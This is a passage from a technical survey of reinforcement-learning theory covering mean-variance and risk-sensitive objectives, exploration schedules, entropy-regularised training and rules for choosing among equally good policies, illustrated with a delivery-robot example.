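*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a two-step example. An agent can stop immediately with 0, or take a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose between a sure 0 and a sure 1. Suppose the total reward must have no variance. An agent whose policy ignores the result of the gamble must stop immediately, for a total of 0. If the policy can depend on the result, the agent can take the 1 after losing the gamble and the 0 after winning it, so its total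 is always 1.

After a lucky gamble, this policy turns down a sure reward of 1. If it always took that reward, its average return would be 1.5. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that, more generally, an agent that has done unexpectedly well may seek losses later to keep the variance small.

They also prove that the planning problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time would show that P = NP. Their proof builds a planning problem from a list of numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8. With probability ½, an episode ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through one room for each number, and in each room it must either gain or lose that amount. The variance is 0 only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the agent has to split the numbers into two groups with equal sums. That is easy for 3, 5 and 8, but no known method is fast for every long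 list of large numbers.

If all rewards are small whole numbers, an algorithm that tracks the running total can find the lowest possible variance for a given average in reasonable time. The problem remains NP-hard, even with small numbers, for policies that depend only on the current state and the time.

A common alternative is to maximise the average minus λ times the variance. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, study this objective for tasks that end at a goal and have no negative rewards. They prove that deciding whether a policy can reach a given score is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it, whether or not P = NP. An optimal policy has to track its accumulated reward up to a bound, after which it can earn as little as possible for the rest of the episode.

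A penalty on variance and a strict limit on it can also lead to different kinds of policy. In another example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, one action pays a sure 0 and the other pays 1 on average, with a variance of 1. If the designer limits the variance to ½, a deterministic policy must take the sure 0, but a policy that picks the riskier action 29% of the time stays within the limit and averages 0.29. Piribauer and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a penalty never requires a randomized policy.

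*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) proposes a practical method for tasks of fixed length. The method starts with a guess y at the average return and penalises the squared distance between the return and y. Ordinary planning can handle this penalty once the state includes the running total of rewards. The method then sets y to the resulting policy's average return and repeats.

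The procedure always converges, but it may not find the best policy. Suppose the staff stop locking the door, so that the desk always yields 10 and the counter always yields 8.5. With λ = 1 and an initial guess of 8.5, the counter scores 8.5 and the desk scores 10 − 1.5² = 7.75. The planner stays with the counter, although the desk yields more and neither option has any variance. An initial guess of 10 would have led it to the desk. Xia and Yu prove that their method finds the best policy overall under an extra condition, which a standard investment problem meets. In their experiments, it also found the best policy for controlling a queue, but only a local optimum for managing an inventory.

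### Ties at the best average

The hard cases all involve giving up some average return for less variance. The problem becomes easy if a designer uses variance only to break ties among policies with the highest expected total. Piribauer and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can then find the policy with the least variance, and that this policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

The equation for surprises helps explain the difference. In each state s, all policies that use only optimal actions have the same expected return J(s). The expected squared surprise of each action therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the policy, so minimising the sum of these values is an ordinary planning problem. If the counter and the door are both optimal, this method picks the counter.

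Trained policies often don't meet the condition. Two of them may tie at 8.5 when an undiscovered policy would earn 9, or their averages may differ by less than the tests can detect. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that suits ties below the maximum. The user specifies a range, and the planner guarantees that the expected total falls within it. Many actions usually remain acceptable, and the planner can use the second-moment equation to prefer those with low variance. This reduces the spread but doesn't guarantee the smallest possible one. The planner also requires a model of the environment in which no state can recur.

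### Planning with the whole distribution

The best action can depend on past reward, so one general solution is to include the running total of past reward in the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call this total the stock in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They combine it with a form of planning that stores the whole distribution of returns for each state, whereas ordinary planning stores only the average.

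The stock can start at any value, which lets one agent aim for different totals. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and aims to finish with a stock as close to 0 as possible. The best policy collects exactly three apples if the stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this method to train a single neural-network agent that could reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong.

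The method doesn't work for every objective. One requirement is that if policy X is at least as good as policy Y from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when the starting point is random. The average minus a variance penalty doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose policy X always earns 8.5 on the ground floor and 10 upstairs, while policy Y always earns 8.5 on both floors, so X is at least as good on each floor. If half the trips start on each floor, X has an average of 9.25 and a variance of 0.5625. With λ = 2, it scores 8.125, which is less than Y's 8.5.

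For tasks with a fixed maximum length, the method can minimise the average squared or absolute distance from a fixed target, maximise the probability of exceeding a fixed target, or maximise CVaR. Its guarantees for absolute distance and CVaR also extend to endless tasks with a discount.

Maximizing the probability of exceeding a target can fail in an endless task. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 1 now or wait, and it maximizes the probability that its discounted return is above 0. By this measure, collecting the reward on the next step is as good as collecting it now. A planner that breaks this tie in favour of waiting will do so at every step, so the robot will never collect the reward.

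CVaR needs one more device, which Ávila Pires and colleagues adapt from work by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011. For a worst share τ, CVaR is the highest value, over all thresholds b, of

b − (1/τ) × E[shortfall of G below b]

For the door policy and the worst quarter, the best threshold is 10. The average shortfall is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so the formula gives 10 − 4 × 1.5 = 4, as before. Planning with a stock can minimise the average shortfall for a fixed threshold, and the planner then searches over thresholds.

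### Objections to variance as a measure of risk

Variance counts unusually high and unusually low returns alike, an objection Szlak and Shamir (2021) raise in *Replay For Safety*. For example, suppose a third policy earns 7 on 85% of its trips and 17 on the other 15%, when it happens to find a second parcel going the same way. It has the same average as the door policy, 8.5, and the same standard deviation, 3.57. But it never earns less than 7, while the door policy earns 0 on 15% of its trips.

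A variance penalty can favour an option that is worse in every episode. In an example from Piribauer and colleagues, one action always returns 0. Another gives a reward of 3 at every step, and the episode ends with probability 0.9 after each step, so its return is always at least 3. Its average return is 3.33, with a variance of 1.11. If the penalty weight λ is above 3, the action that returns 0 scores higher.

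A policy with low variance can also be dangerous. A robot that drives down the stairs on every trip has perfectly consistent results. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) describes a similar case in a grid world where dangerous squares end the episode. A policy that headed for the dangerous squares as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible. Choosing the policy with the lowest variance among those with equal average return therefore rules out the robot that always falls only if the reward for falling is low enough to bring its average return below the others'.

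**Tail measures.** CVaR answers the complaint about good surprises because it looks only at the worst episodes. The worst-quarter average is 7 for the policy that sometimes finds a second parcel and 4 for the door policy. The exponential formula from the previous section also separates them when applied to returns instead of arrival times:

U = (1/β) log E[e^(βG)]

For β close to 0, U is approximately the average plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalises spread. With β = −0.1, the policy with the lucky finds scores 8.00 and the door policy 7.71. Without a discount, planning for this measure doesn't require a running total, but Tamar and colleagues consider β unintuitive to set.

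The most cautious tail measure is the worst possible return. Szlak and Shamir note that it can be too pessimistic, since a policy that fails once in a million trips scores the same as one that always fails. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a milder version that ignores bad outcomes below a chosen probability. The score can change abruptly with the cut-off. The door policy scores 0 if the measure ignores the worst 10% of outcomes, but it scores 10 and beats the counter if the measure ignores the worst 20%.

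CVaR changes more gradually. The door policy averages 0 over its worst 15% of episodes, 2.5 over the worst 20% and 7 over the worst half. The choice of share still matters, because a policy that fails on 5% of episodes and one that fails on 15% both average 0 over their worst 5%.

**Explicit constraints.** Tail measures still depend on the reward. If falling down the stairs and finding a locked door both earn 0, CVaR treats them as equally bad. A designer could give falls a large negative reward, but Geibel and Wysotzki object that this leaves the probability of a fall unknown. They also think it inappropriate to assign a numerical value to an accident that could kill people. They define risk separately from reward, as the probability that an episode enters an error state, and maximise expected return subject to a limit on that probability.

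This risk, the probability of an error, equals the undiscounted expected total of a second signal, which is 1 if the agent enters an error state and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm maximises a weighted combination of return and safety, gradually increasing the weight on return until the risk would exceed the limit.

A constraint of this kind requires a list of error states and enough data to estimate a small probability. It takes about 300 accident-free trips to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% per trip. García and Fernández point out that an agent that learns the risk from experience must also enter error states repeatedly. In a business simulation where the error was bankruptcy, they found that such an agent went bankrupt too rarely to learn what to avoid.

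Their own method treats any state too far from those already recorded as risky, and switches to a safe but mediocre baseline policy there. In the same simulation, it had no bankruptcies when it made small or moderate changes to the baseline's actions. Larger changes produced its highest profits but also a few bankruptcies.

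## Theory: how much randomness a good policy keeps

Any agent with a good strategy, like García and Fernández's, has to choose between using it and testing alternatives. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The word "exploration" has several meanings, and how much of it an agent should keep depends on what it is for.

### Three things called exploration

In the original sense, a learner explores when it tries an action to find out how good it is. The delivery robot takes the right corridor, records the result and updates its estimates, so its later trips may differ. Researchers measure how often such a learner picks an action other than the one it currently rates best. They also measure regret, which is the expected reward from choosing the best action every time minus the expected reward of the learner's own choices:

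regret = Σ gap(a) × N(a)

Here gap(a) is how much worse action a is than the best one, and N(a) is the expected number of times the learner picks action a.

A frozen policy that picks actions at random is also said to explore. The usual measure is action entropy, which for a single state s is

H = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a. The entropy is 0 bits if the policy always picks the same action, 0.47 for a 90–10 split between two actions, and 1 for a fair coin toss. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, average it over states, giving more weight to those the policy visits more.

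The third meaning is visiting many different states. State-visit entropy uses the same formula, with the share of time spent in each state in place of the action probabilities. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) gives a method for finding a policy whose state-visit entropy is close to the maximum. The method uses one routine that plans for a given reward and another that estimates how often a policy visits each state.

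A policy can have high entropy by one of these measures and zero by the other. A robot that patrols eight rooms in a fixed order, with equal time in each, has a state-visit entropy of 3 bits and an action entropy of 0. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between two buttons, neither of which moves it out of the mail room, has a state-visit entropy of 0 and an action entropy of 1 bit.

Exploration can improve an agent's later decisions only if the agent is still learning. A robot with a fixed policy therefore learns nothing from high entropy of either kind, although its records may help another agent. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk and Kamoski, 2026) presents wide coverage of states as a way to collect data before any task reward is available.

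### Free and costly randomness

Suppose a robot chooses between two actions at every step, one of which earns 1 more reward than the other, and picks at random 10% of the time. Half of the random picks land on the better action, so the robot tests the worse one on 5% of steps and loses 0.05 reward per step on average. If the two actions were equally good, picking at random would not reduce its average reward.

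A policy's entropy doesn't show whether its randomness lowers return. A coin toss between two equally good corridors has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a coin toss between a corridor and a worse route by the stairs. A report of a policy's entropy should therefore also give its regret.

Randomness that lowers return also breaks an exact tie. Suppose a policy averages 8.5 per trip, and a designer makes it choose at random 10% of the time at one junction, where the wrong turn lowers the return by 1. The average drops to 8.45. The changed policy can tie with the original only if something offsets the loss, such as a better underlying route or information that a learner uses to earn more later. Tests may still fail to detect the difference. If returns vary as much as the door policy's, each policy needs about 40,000 trips before a difference of 0.05 is twice its standard error.

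*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes undirected exploration, which relies on chance, from directed exploration, which uses what the agent has learned to seek out rarely tried or informative actions. The 10% rule is undirected, so the robot keeps testing an action at the same rate even after a thousand bad results.

### Exploring for ever or stopping

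In an environment that never changes, exploring at a fixed rate wastes reward. If this exploration loses an average of 0.05 reward per step, regret reaches 500 after 10,000 steps and keeps growing linearly.

Stopping too early can be worse. Suppose the right corridor is better, but 10% of trips through it fail, and the robot abandons it for good if all its test trips fail. The chance of wrongly abandoning it is 10% with one test, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. Each extra test makes the error ten times rarer, so a robot that will work ten times as long needs about one more test to keep the expected loss the same. The number of tests therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the robot's working life. Lai and Robbins proved the general result in 1985. As *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) summarises it, the regret of any learner that performs well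 across all fixed problems of this kind must grow at least logarithmically.

A learner can keep regret low by testing the other action less and less often. If it does so on step t with probability 1/t, it makes about 9.8 tests in 10,000 steps and 14.4 in a million. If the two actions' average rewards differ by 1, its regret after 10,000 steps is about 9.8 instead of 500.

This schedule works badly if the world changes. Suppose the neglected action becomes the better one at step 5,000, while the familiar action's reward stays the same. There is a one-half chance that the learner won't try the neglected action between then and step 10,000. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that any policy that tries an action too rarely can miss a change for a long time, so no policy can guarantee regret of lower order than √T over T steps in a changing world.

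A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the other action becomes better by 1 once every M steps, and a single test is enough to reveal it. A learner that tests with probability p at each step loses p per step on tests. After each change it waits about 1/p steps before noticing, so its total loss per step is about

p + 1/(pM)

The loss is lowest when the testing rate p is 1/√M. With one change in 10,000 steps, the best rate is one test every 100 steps, and the total loss is about 200, or 2√T.

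The robot that tests once in 20 steps has the right rate for a world that changes every 400 steps. It loses 0.05 per step on tests and 0.05 on late discoveries. If changes come every 40,000 steps, one test in 200 steps is enough, and switching to that rate cuts the total loss from about 0.05 per step to 0.01. If changes keep arriving at a steady rate, the best testing rate never falls to zero. Amin and colleagues cite an early demonstration by Sutton in 1990, in which agents in changing mazes had to take actions that seemed inferior to learn efficiently, even though this could reduce their short-term reward.

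A learner can also react to changes it detects in the rewards. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) proposes algorithms that do this. One of them has a regret of order √(Tγ log(T/γ)), where γ is the number of changes, and it outperformed existing methods on simulated rewards and recorded web-page clicks. Detection works best when the familiar action gets worse, because the learner notices the loss immediately. The learner can't detect an improvement in an action it never tries, so it has to continue some testing.

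### Training with a temperature

Many training algorithms build randomness into the objective. Entropy-regularised learning maximises the expected discounted reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is often the one that picks every action with equal probability. The penalty in each state is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

where π_ref is the reference policy, log is the natural logarithm and τ is called the temperature. If the reference picks all n actions equally, the divergence is log n minus the entropy, so the penalty acts as a bonus for randomness. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

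π_ref(a|s) × e^(q(s,a)/τ)

where q(s,a) is the value of the action, including any later penalties.

This rule makes the policy most random where choosing a worse action loses little return. Suppose two actions differ in value by 1, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and the temperature is 0.34. The robot then takes the worse action 5% of the time, as it did under the 10% rule. With a gap of 5, it takes the worse action less than once in a million steps, and with a gap of 0.01, it does so 49% of the time.

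Bolland and colleagues argue that entropy bonuses also help by making the objective easier to optimise. In their example, a car starts on the higher of two valley floors and should cross a peak to reach the lower one. The best controller has a return of 71.8, but an algorithm that improves in small steps can get stuck at a local optimum of 62.2. With an action-entropy bonus large enough to remove the local optimum, the controller that maximises the new objective has a return of only 64.1. With a state-visit entropy bonus that also removes it, the return is only 0.1 below the best, but this bonus requires estimates of how often each policy visits each position. They suggest that a designer may need to vary the size of the bonus during training.

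### Which optimal policy remains

As the temperature falls to zero, randomness that lowers return disappears. If several policies are optimal, the way the temperature falls determines which one remains. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with finitely many states and actions, ordinary training approaches the optimal policy with the smallest total divergence from the reference policy. This total weights each state by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted.

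They also propose using two temperatures. The algorithm calculates action values at a temperature σ and picks actions at a higher temperature τ. Both fall to zero, but σ falls faster, for example as σ = τ². The policy converges to the reference policy restricted to optimal actions. If the reference policy gives all actions equal probability, the final policy picks each optimal action in a state with equal probability.

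Suppose the delivery robot can leave the mail room by an east door or a west door, and both are optimal. The east door leads to an atrium with two onward corridors, both optimal. The west door leads to a lobby with two corridors, only one of which is optimal. The episode ends after the second choice, the discount factor is 0.9, and the reference policy picks each option with probability 1/2 in every state.

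In the atrium, the robot can follow the reference exactly and pays no penalty. In the lobby, it has to take the one good corridor almost every time, which is a divergence of log 2 and a penalty of τ log 2. The lobby is one step away, so the discount reduces this penalty to 0.9 × τ log 2 when the robot chooses a door. The odds of choosing the east door over the west door are therefore

e^(0.9 × τ log 2 / τ) = 2^0.9 ≈ 1.87

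or a probability of about 65%. The temperature cancels out, so lowering it further doesn't bring the two doors closer to equality.

With separate temperatures, the penalty is 0.9 × σ log 2, but the robot still divides by τ when it picks a door, so the odds of taking the east door become 2^(0.9σ/τ). With σ = τ², the robot takes the east door 51.6% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 50.2% at τ = 0.01, approaching 50% as τ goes to 0.

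The two limits maximise different kinds of variety. Ordinary training makes the first choice less varied so that the policy more often reaches the atrium, where it can choose freely again. That policy's total discounted action entropy is 1.52 bits, compared with 1.45 for the policy that treats both doors equally. The imbalance grows with longer tasks. If the east door led to an endless series of places like the atrium and the west door to an endless series like the lobby, ordinary training would favour the east door by 2⁹, or 512, to 1. In a three-state example with the same discount factor, Jhaveri and colleagues found that ordinary training settled entirely on one of two optimal first actions, while the two-temperature method kept both.

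### Which returns the robot learns to expect

The choice between optimal policies also affects how returns vary. Once training has fixed the probability of every action in every state, the rest of the return distribution depends on the environment.

Suppose the counter and the door from the earlier example are both optimal, with an average return of 8.5. The two-temperature method uses each on half of its trips, so it fails to deliver 7.5% of parcels. If the layout beyond them led ordinary training to use the door on 65% of trips, it would fail to deliver 9.8%. Both policies have the same expected return, but they fail at different rates because ordinary training is affected by how many equally good options lie further along each route.

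Jhaveri and colleagues tested a similar case in which one action always returns 2 and another returns 0 or 4 with equal probability. Under ordinary training, the estimated return distribution depended on whether the computer stored numbers with 32 or 64 bits. With two temperatures, the estimates were close to the intended distribution at both precisions, although rounding still had some effect.

The theorem doesn't specify how low the temperatures must be for a given accuracy, and it treats actions as tied only if their values are exactly equal. If the door were worth 8.51, the policy would always choose it in the limit, even though a tester would struggle to measure the difference. When actions are tied, the policy uses them equally, so a designer who wants the counter every time needs one of the tie-breakers from the previous section.

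### When a reward for exploring works

Designers often add intrinsic rewards, which an agent receives for the experience itself, such as reaching rarely visited states or making surprising observations. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask whether a policy that maximises such a reward collects the most informative evidence available.

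One way to compare how well policies explore is by the records they collect. Policy X explores at least as well as policy Y if some procedure can turn X's records into a faithful imitation of the records Y would have produced. The same procedure must work in every world the agent considers possible, so it can't depend on which one is real. X is allowed to take longer than Y to collect its records.

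One counterexample concerns state-visit entropy. An agent makes a single move from its starting state to state 0 or state 1, then stays there forever. It is in one of two possible worlds. The action TEST leads to state 0 in the first world and state 1 in the second, so it reveals which world the agent is in. The action RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability in both worlds, so its outcome doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

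With a discount factor of 0.9, the starting state accounts for 10% of the discounted time. TEST puts the other 90% in a single state, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. RANDOM splits that 90% equally between two states, for an entropy of 1.37 bits. Every policy that maximises state-visit entropy therefore always chooses RANDOM, and guessing from its records what TEST would have shown is no more accurate than a coin toss. In any single run, the agent never leaves its second state, so the added variety in states visited exists only across runs.

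Rewards for learning about the world do better. Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds, and the agent initially gives each some probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that if one policy explores strictly better than another, it has a higher total information gain, which is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which world is real. The guarantee requires an undiscounted total and can fail with infinitely many worlds. They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, but prove that no algorithm can compute it for every policy.

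These results describe the best possible policy for each reward, which a training algorithm may not find. A learner may also collect evidence during training that its final policy never would. In some environments no policy can learn everything, because the first action reveals one hidden fact and makes another impossible to discover.

### Safety arguments for and against

Continued exploration can make a robot safer when its surroundings change. If a robot has stopped testing alternatives, it may keep using a hazardous corridor after a safer one has opened. A learner that alternates between two equally good corridors keeps its estimates of both up to date without lowering its expected return.

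The main argument against continued exploration is that an agent can't recover from some of the things it tries. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every environment of a broad class must "try everything" infinitely often. They therefore end up either destroyed or incapacitated, which the paper defines as having lost access to every way of being destroyed. For an advanced agent in the real world, such as an autopilot, being incapacitated would mean a huge loss of ability. The theorem excludes environments where the agent is guaranteed near-maximal rewards for ever. An agent that recognised such a guarantee could stop exploring, which would amount to freezing its policy.

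Testing less and less often doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the robot passes the top of the stairs once per trip and tries driving down them on trip t with probability 1/(t+1). Its chance of avoiding the stairs for n trips is 1/(n+1), which is 1% after 99 trips and approaches zero. If the probability falls faster, as 1/(t+1)², the robot has a 50% chance of never trying the stairs, but also a 50% chance of never trying a harmless and possibly better corridor that it tests on the same schedule.

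How an agent explores therefore matters as much as how often it explores. Amin and colleagues warn that random exploration can repeatedly select unsafe actions, especially in robotics. A directed learner can avoid an action after one bad result, but this doesn't help if the first bad result is fatal.

Jhaveri and colleagues suggest using the reference policy to make a worrying action rare without banning it, since it may be the only good option in some states. Suppose the reference policy gives such an action a probability of 1%, and the action ties with a safer one. The policy in the two-temperature limit then takes it 1% of the time. Ordinary training can produce a policy that takes it far more often if the safer action leads to states where the robot must depart from the reference policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worrying action's share rises to 39% if the safer action leads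 to one step where the only optimal action has a reference probability of 1%, and to 96% if it leads to two such steps in a row.

Even a 1% chance per trip is too much for an irreversible action, because over 100 trips the action has a 63% chance of happening at least once. A designer can exclude the stairs and still let the robot test corridors, where a wrong turn wastes only a few seconds. The rate of testing can match how often the building changes. To do this, the designer must know in advance which actions are irreversible. If nobody knows, freezing the policy prevents further experiments, but a person or a separate monitor has to notice when the building has changed.

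## Theory: choosing between tied policies when the criteria conflict

When tied policies each do best on a different criterion, such as speed, consistency or continued exploration, the designer needs a rule for choosing between them. Four common rules can lead to different choices from the same test results.

### Four rules and three policies

Suppose three versions of the delivery robot all average a return of 8.5, counting any trips that test other routes. The building changes often, so its manager values these tests.

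| Policy | Average return | Average steps to goal | Standard deviation of return | Test trips per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.5 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Scout | 8.5 | 26 | 2 | 10 |
| Steady | 8.5 | 30 | 1 | 0 |

Under a strict order, the designer ranks the criteria and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. Bias optimality works this way, with long-run average reward ranked first. A weighted sum multiplies each criterion by a weight and adds the results, as the lower confidence bound does with average and spread. A third rule sets a limit on one criterion and optimises another within it. A fourth rule discards any policy if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A person then chooses from the rest, which researchers call the Pareto set.

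| Rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order: speed, then consistency | Speeds tie if within 5 steps of the fastest | Direct |
| | Within 6 steps | Scout |
| | Within 10 steps | Steady |
| Weighted sum: steps + w × standard deviation | w below 5 | Direct |
| | w above 5 | Steady |
| Fewest steps within a limit on standard deviation | Limit of 3 | Direct |
| | Limit of 2 | Scout |
| | Limit of 1 | Steady |
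| Show the unbeaten policies | All three criteria | All three |
| | Consistency left out | Direct and Scout |
| | Speed left out | Scout and Steady |

A strict order needs a tolerance because measured averages are almost never exactly equal. Without one, the top criterion decides nearly every case, however small the difference. The designer must also measure the tolerance from the fastest policy, because applying it to each pair separately can leave no winner. With a pairwise tolerance of 6 steps, Scout beats Direct and Steady beats Scout on consistency, but Direct beats Steady on speed.

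Agents can also train directly on a strict order of criteria. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives algorithms for this and proves that they converge. Adding thresholds makes this harder. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods had no guarantees because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them. Some of these methods also failed to reach the goal.

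The weighted sum of steps and standard deviation never selects Scout, even though neither Direct nor Steady beats it on both criteria. At w = 5, Direct and Steady both score 35 and Scout scores 36 (lower is better), and at any other weight Scout loses to one of them by more. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that this limitation is general, because no linear weighting selects policies on the parts of the frontier of best trade-offs that curve inwards.

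Scout can rank first if test trips also count. With w = 5 and a credit of 0.2 steps for each test trip per 100, Scout scores 34, Direct 34.6 and Steady 35. At a credit of 0.1, Direct ranks first again, and few managers could say which of the two credits is right.

A limit is easier to explain, and changing it has no effect until it crosses some policy's score. But when the limit is close to a policy's score, measurement error can decide the result. If returns were roughly normally distributed, an estimate of Scout's standard deviation of 2 from 100 trips would have a standard error of about 0.14. A limit of 2.1 would then wrongly exclude Scout in about one test in four. The designer also has to decide what happens if no policy meets the limit. The version in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* chooses the policy that comes closest.

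Showing the unbeaten policies to a person requires no weights or limits, but which policies are unbeaten depends on the criteria chosen. Adding criteria tends to leave more policies unbeaten, so the person may have to choose from a long list.

### Meeting a target instead of maximising

These rules are for choosing between finished policies. Dima and colleagues instead apply extra criteria while the agent is choosing its actions. Their planner keeps the expected total reward within a range the user specifies, rather than maximising it, because an agent that maximises a flawed measure may find extreme, unintended ways to score well.

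With a single measure of reward, the planner calculates the lowest and highest expected totals achievable after each action. It then picks a candidate action by any method the designer chooses. If the target range doesn't fit within that action's achievable totals, the planner shifts the target just far enough to fit, and sometimes takes another action whose totals miss the target on the opposite side. After each move, it sets a new achievable target for the state it has reached.

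Suppose the target is an expected total between 5.5 and 6.5. The atrium route can give anything from 7 to 9, and the basement route anything from 2 to 5. If a safety criterion favours the atrium, the planner can aim for 7 there and 5 in the basement, and take the atrium on 75% of trips. The average is then 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.5, the upper limit of the target range.

The planner could also keep each later target one point wide, aiming for 7 to 8 in the atrium and 4 to 5 in the basement. It would then have to split the trips equally to guarantee the original range. Narrower targets therefore give the planner more freedom in the current choice and less in later ones.

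The same method works with several measures at once, including the probabilities of events. A user could require that a policy make a delivery on at least 90% of trips and collide on at most 1%, without saying how many deliveries a collision is worth.

Dima and colleagues suggest three kinds of criteria for choosing the candidate action:

- **Information.** If the planner's model of the world is imperfect, the agent can prefer actions from which it expects to learn more.
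- **Performance.** The agent can prefer actions that lead to a low variance in the total. A quick approximation is to prefer actions whose shifted target stays close to the original one.
- **Safety.** The agent can avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, stay close to a default policy learned from people, or choose at random among adequate actions.

They call the first of these safety measures disordering potential. It is the highest entropy that the future sequence of states could have if the agent malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. For a state s that doesn't end the episode,

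H(s) = log Σ e^(H(s,a))

where the sum runs over the available actions a, and H(s,a) is the entropy that follows from taking action a and then behaving as unpredictably as possible. Suppose every exit from a room leads with certainty to a different place where the episode ends. A room with one exit then has a disordering potential of 0, and a room with eight exits has log 8, or 3 bits.

One proposal is for the agent to choose actions at random, with lower probabilities for those with worse combined scores, because minimising any safety score outright would be another form of extreme optimisation. The combined score is a weighted sum, so the designer still has to choose the weights. The criteria can also conflict. For example, a room with eight exits may be the best place to learn about the building but score worse on another criterion.

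The argument for random choice is that a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be unusually harmful. This is less reassuring where many of the adequate actions are harmful, such as at the top of a staircase. The guarantee also covers only the average, so the variance criterion matters.

### A slower policy that is easier to check

The choice between tied policies can also depend on how much of the environment people would have to inspect. *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines a SafeZone as a set of states that contains most of a policy's runs from start to finish. A good SafeZone has few states and a low escape probability, which is the chance that a run ever leaves the set. A manufacturer could test the states in the zone thoroughly and have the machine alert an operator whenever it leaves the zone.

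One comparison of two policies uses a 30-by-30 grid. The robot starts in the middle of the left edge and must reach the middle of the right edge within 300 steps. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot drifts one square down. One policy goes right until it reaches the far edge and then climbs to the goal. The other returns to the middle row after every drift before continuing right.

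For the policy that climbs at the end, the best method needed 250 of the 900 squares (28%) to cover just over 80% of runs, while 14% of the squares covered more than 85% of runs for the policy that corrects each drift. Cohen and colleagues report that the second policy takes more steps on average, because the robot tries to climb even from the bottom row, where a drift can't push it any lower.

The difference in steps must be tiny on this grid. If the bottom edge is ignored, both policies average 36.25 steps. The robot would need about 15 uncorrected drifts to reach that edge, but it typically has three or four on the whole crossing. The designer therefore gets a zone about half the size with almost no loss of speed.

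Finding the smallest SafeZone is NP-hard, even with a complete model of the environment. Choosing the most visited squares can fail badly. With a limit of 60 squares, this method produced a disconnected set that contained no complete run. Cohen and colleagues propose an algorithm that samples runs and favours those that add few new squares. At most, the set it returns has slightly more than twice the smallest possible size and twice the permitted escape probability.

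Like low variance, a small SafeZone doesn't make a policy safe, because the states inside it can be dangerous. The measure is useful only if somebody then checks those states.

### Differences missing from the list of criteria

All of these methods require the designer to know which differences matter. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding differences the designer may not have thought of. It starts with a set of policies trained for several objectives and records 50 runs of each. A neural network condenses each run into three numbers, which are averaged across runs to summarise the policy's behaviour. The method then flags pairs of policies with similar scores but very different behaviour.

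Mone and colleagues' simplest test is a game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. In one version, treasures lie on both sides of the start, so policies with similar scores may send the submarine in opposite directions. Mone and colleagues used two measures of how well closeness in score matched closeness in behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match. The results were 0.51 and 0.47 for this version, and 0.99 and 1.00 for a version with all the treasures along one curve.

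An individual pair of policies can still be important when the overall match is high. For 160 policies for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, both measures were about 0.95, but the method flagged two neighbouring policies, numbers 50 and 51, that looked clearly different on video. One lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. The method also flagged a pair among 80 policies for a simulated running robot, but their differences were hard to see.

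The method doesn't show whether a difference matters. If the left side of the map is restricted territory, the direction the submarine takes is critical, but the scores don't reflect this. Mone and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know where the policy will operate. The neural network's summaries are also imprecise. In the game with one curve of treasures, neighbouring policies should all have been equally far apart in behaviour, but the measured distances ranged from 0.2 to 0.55.

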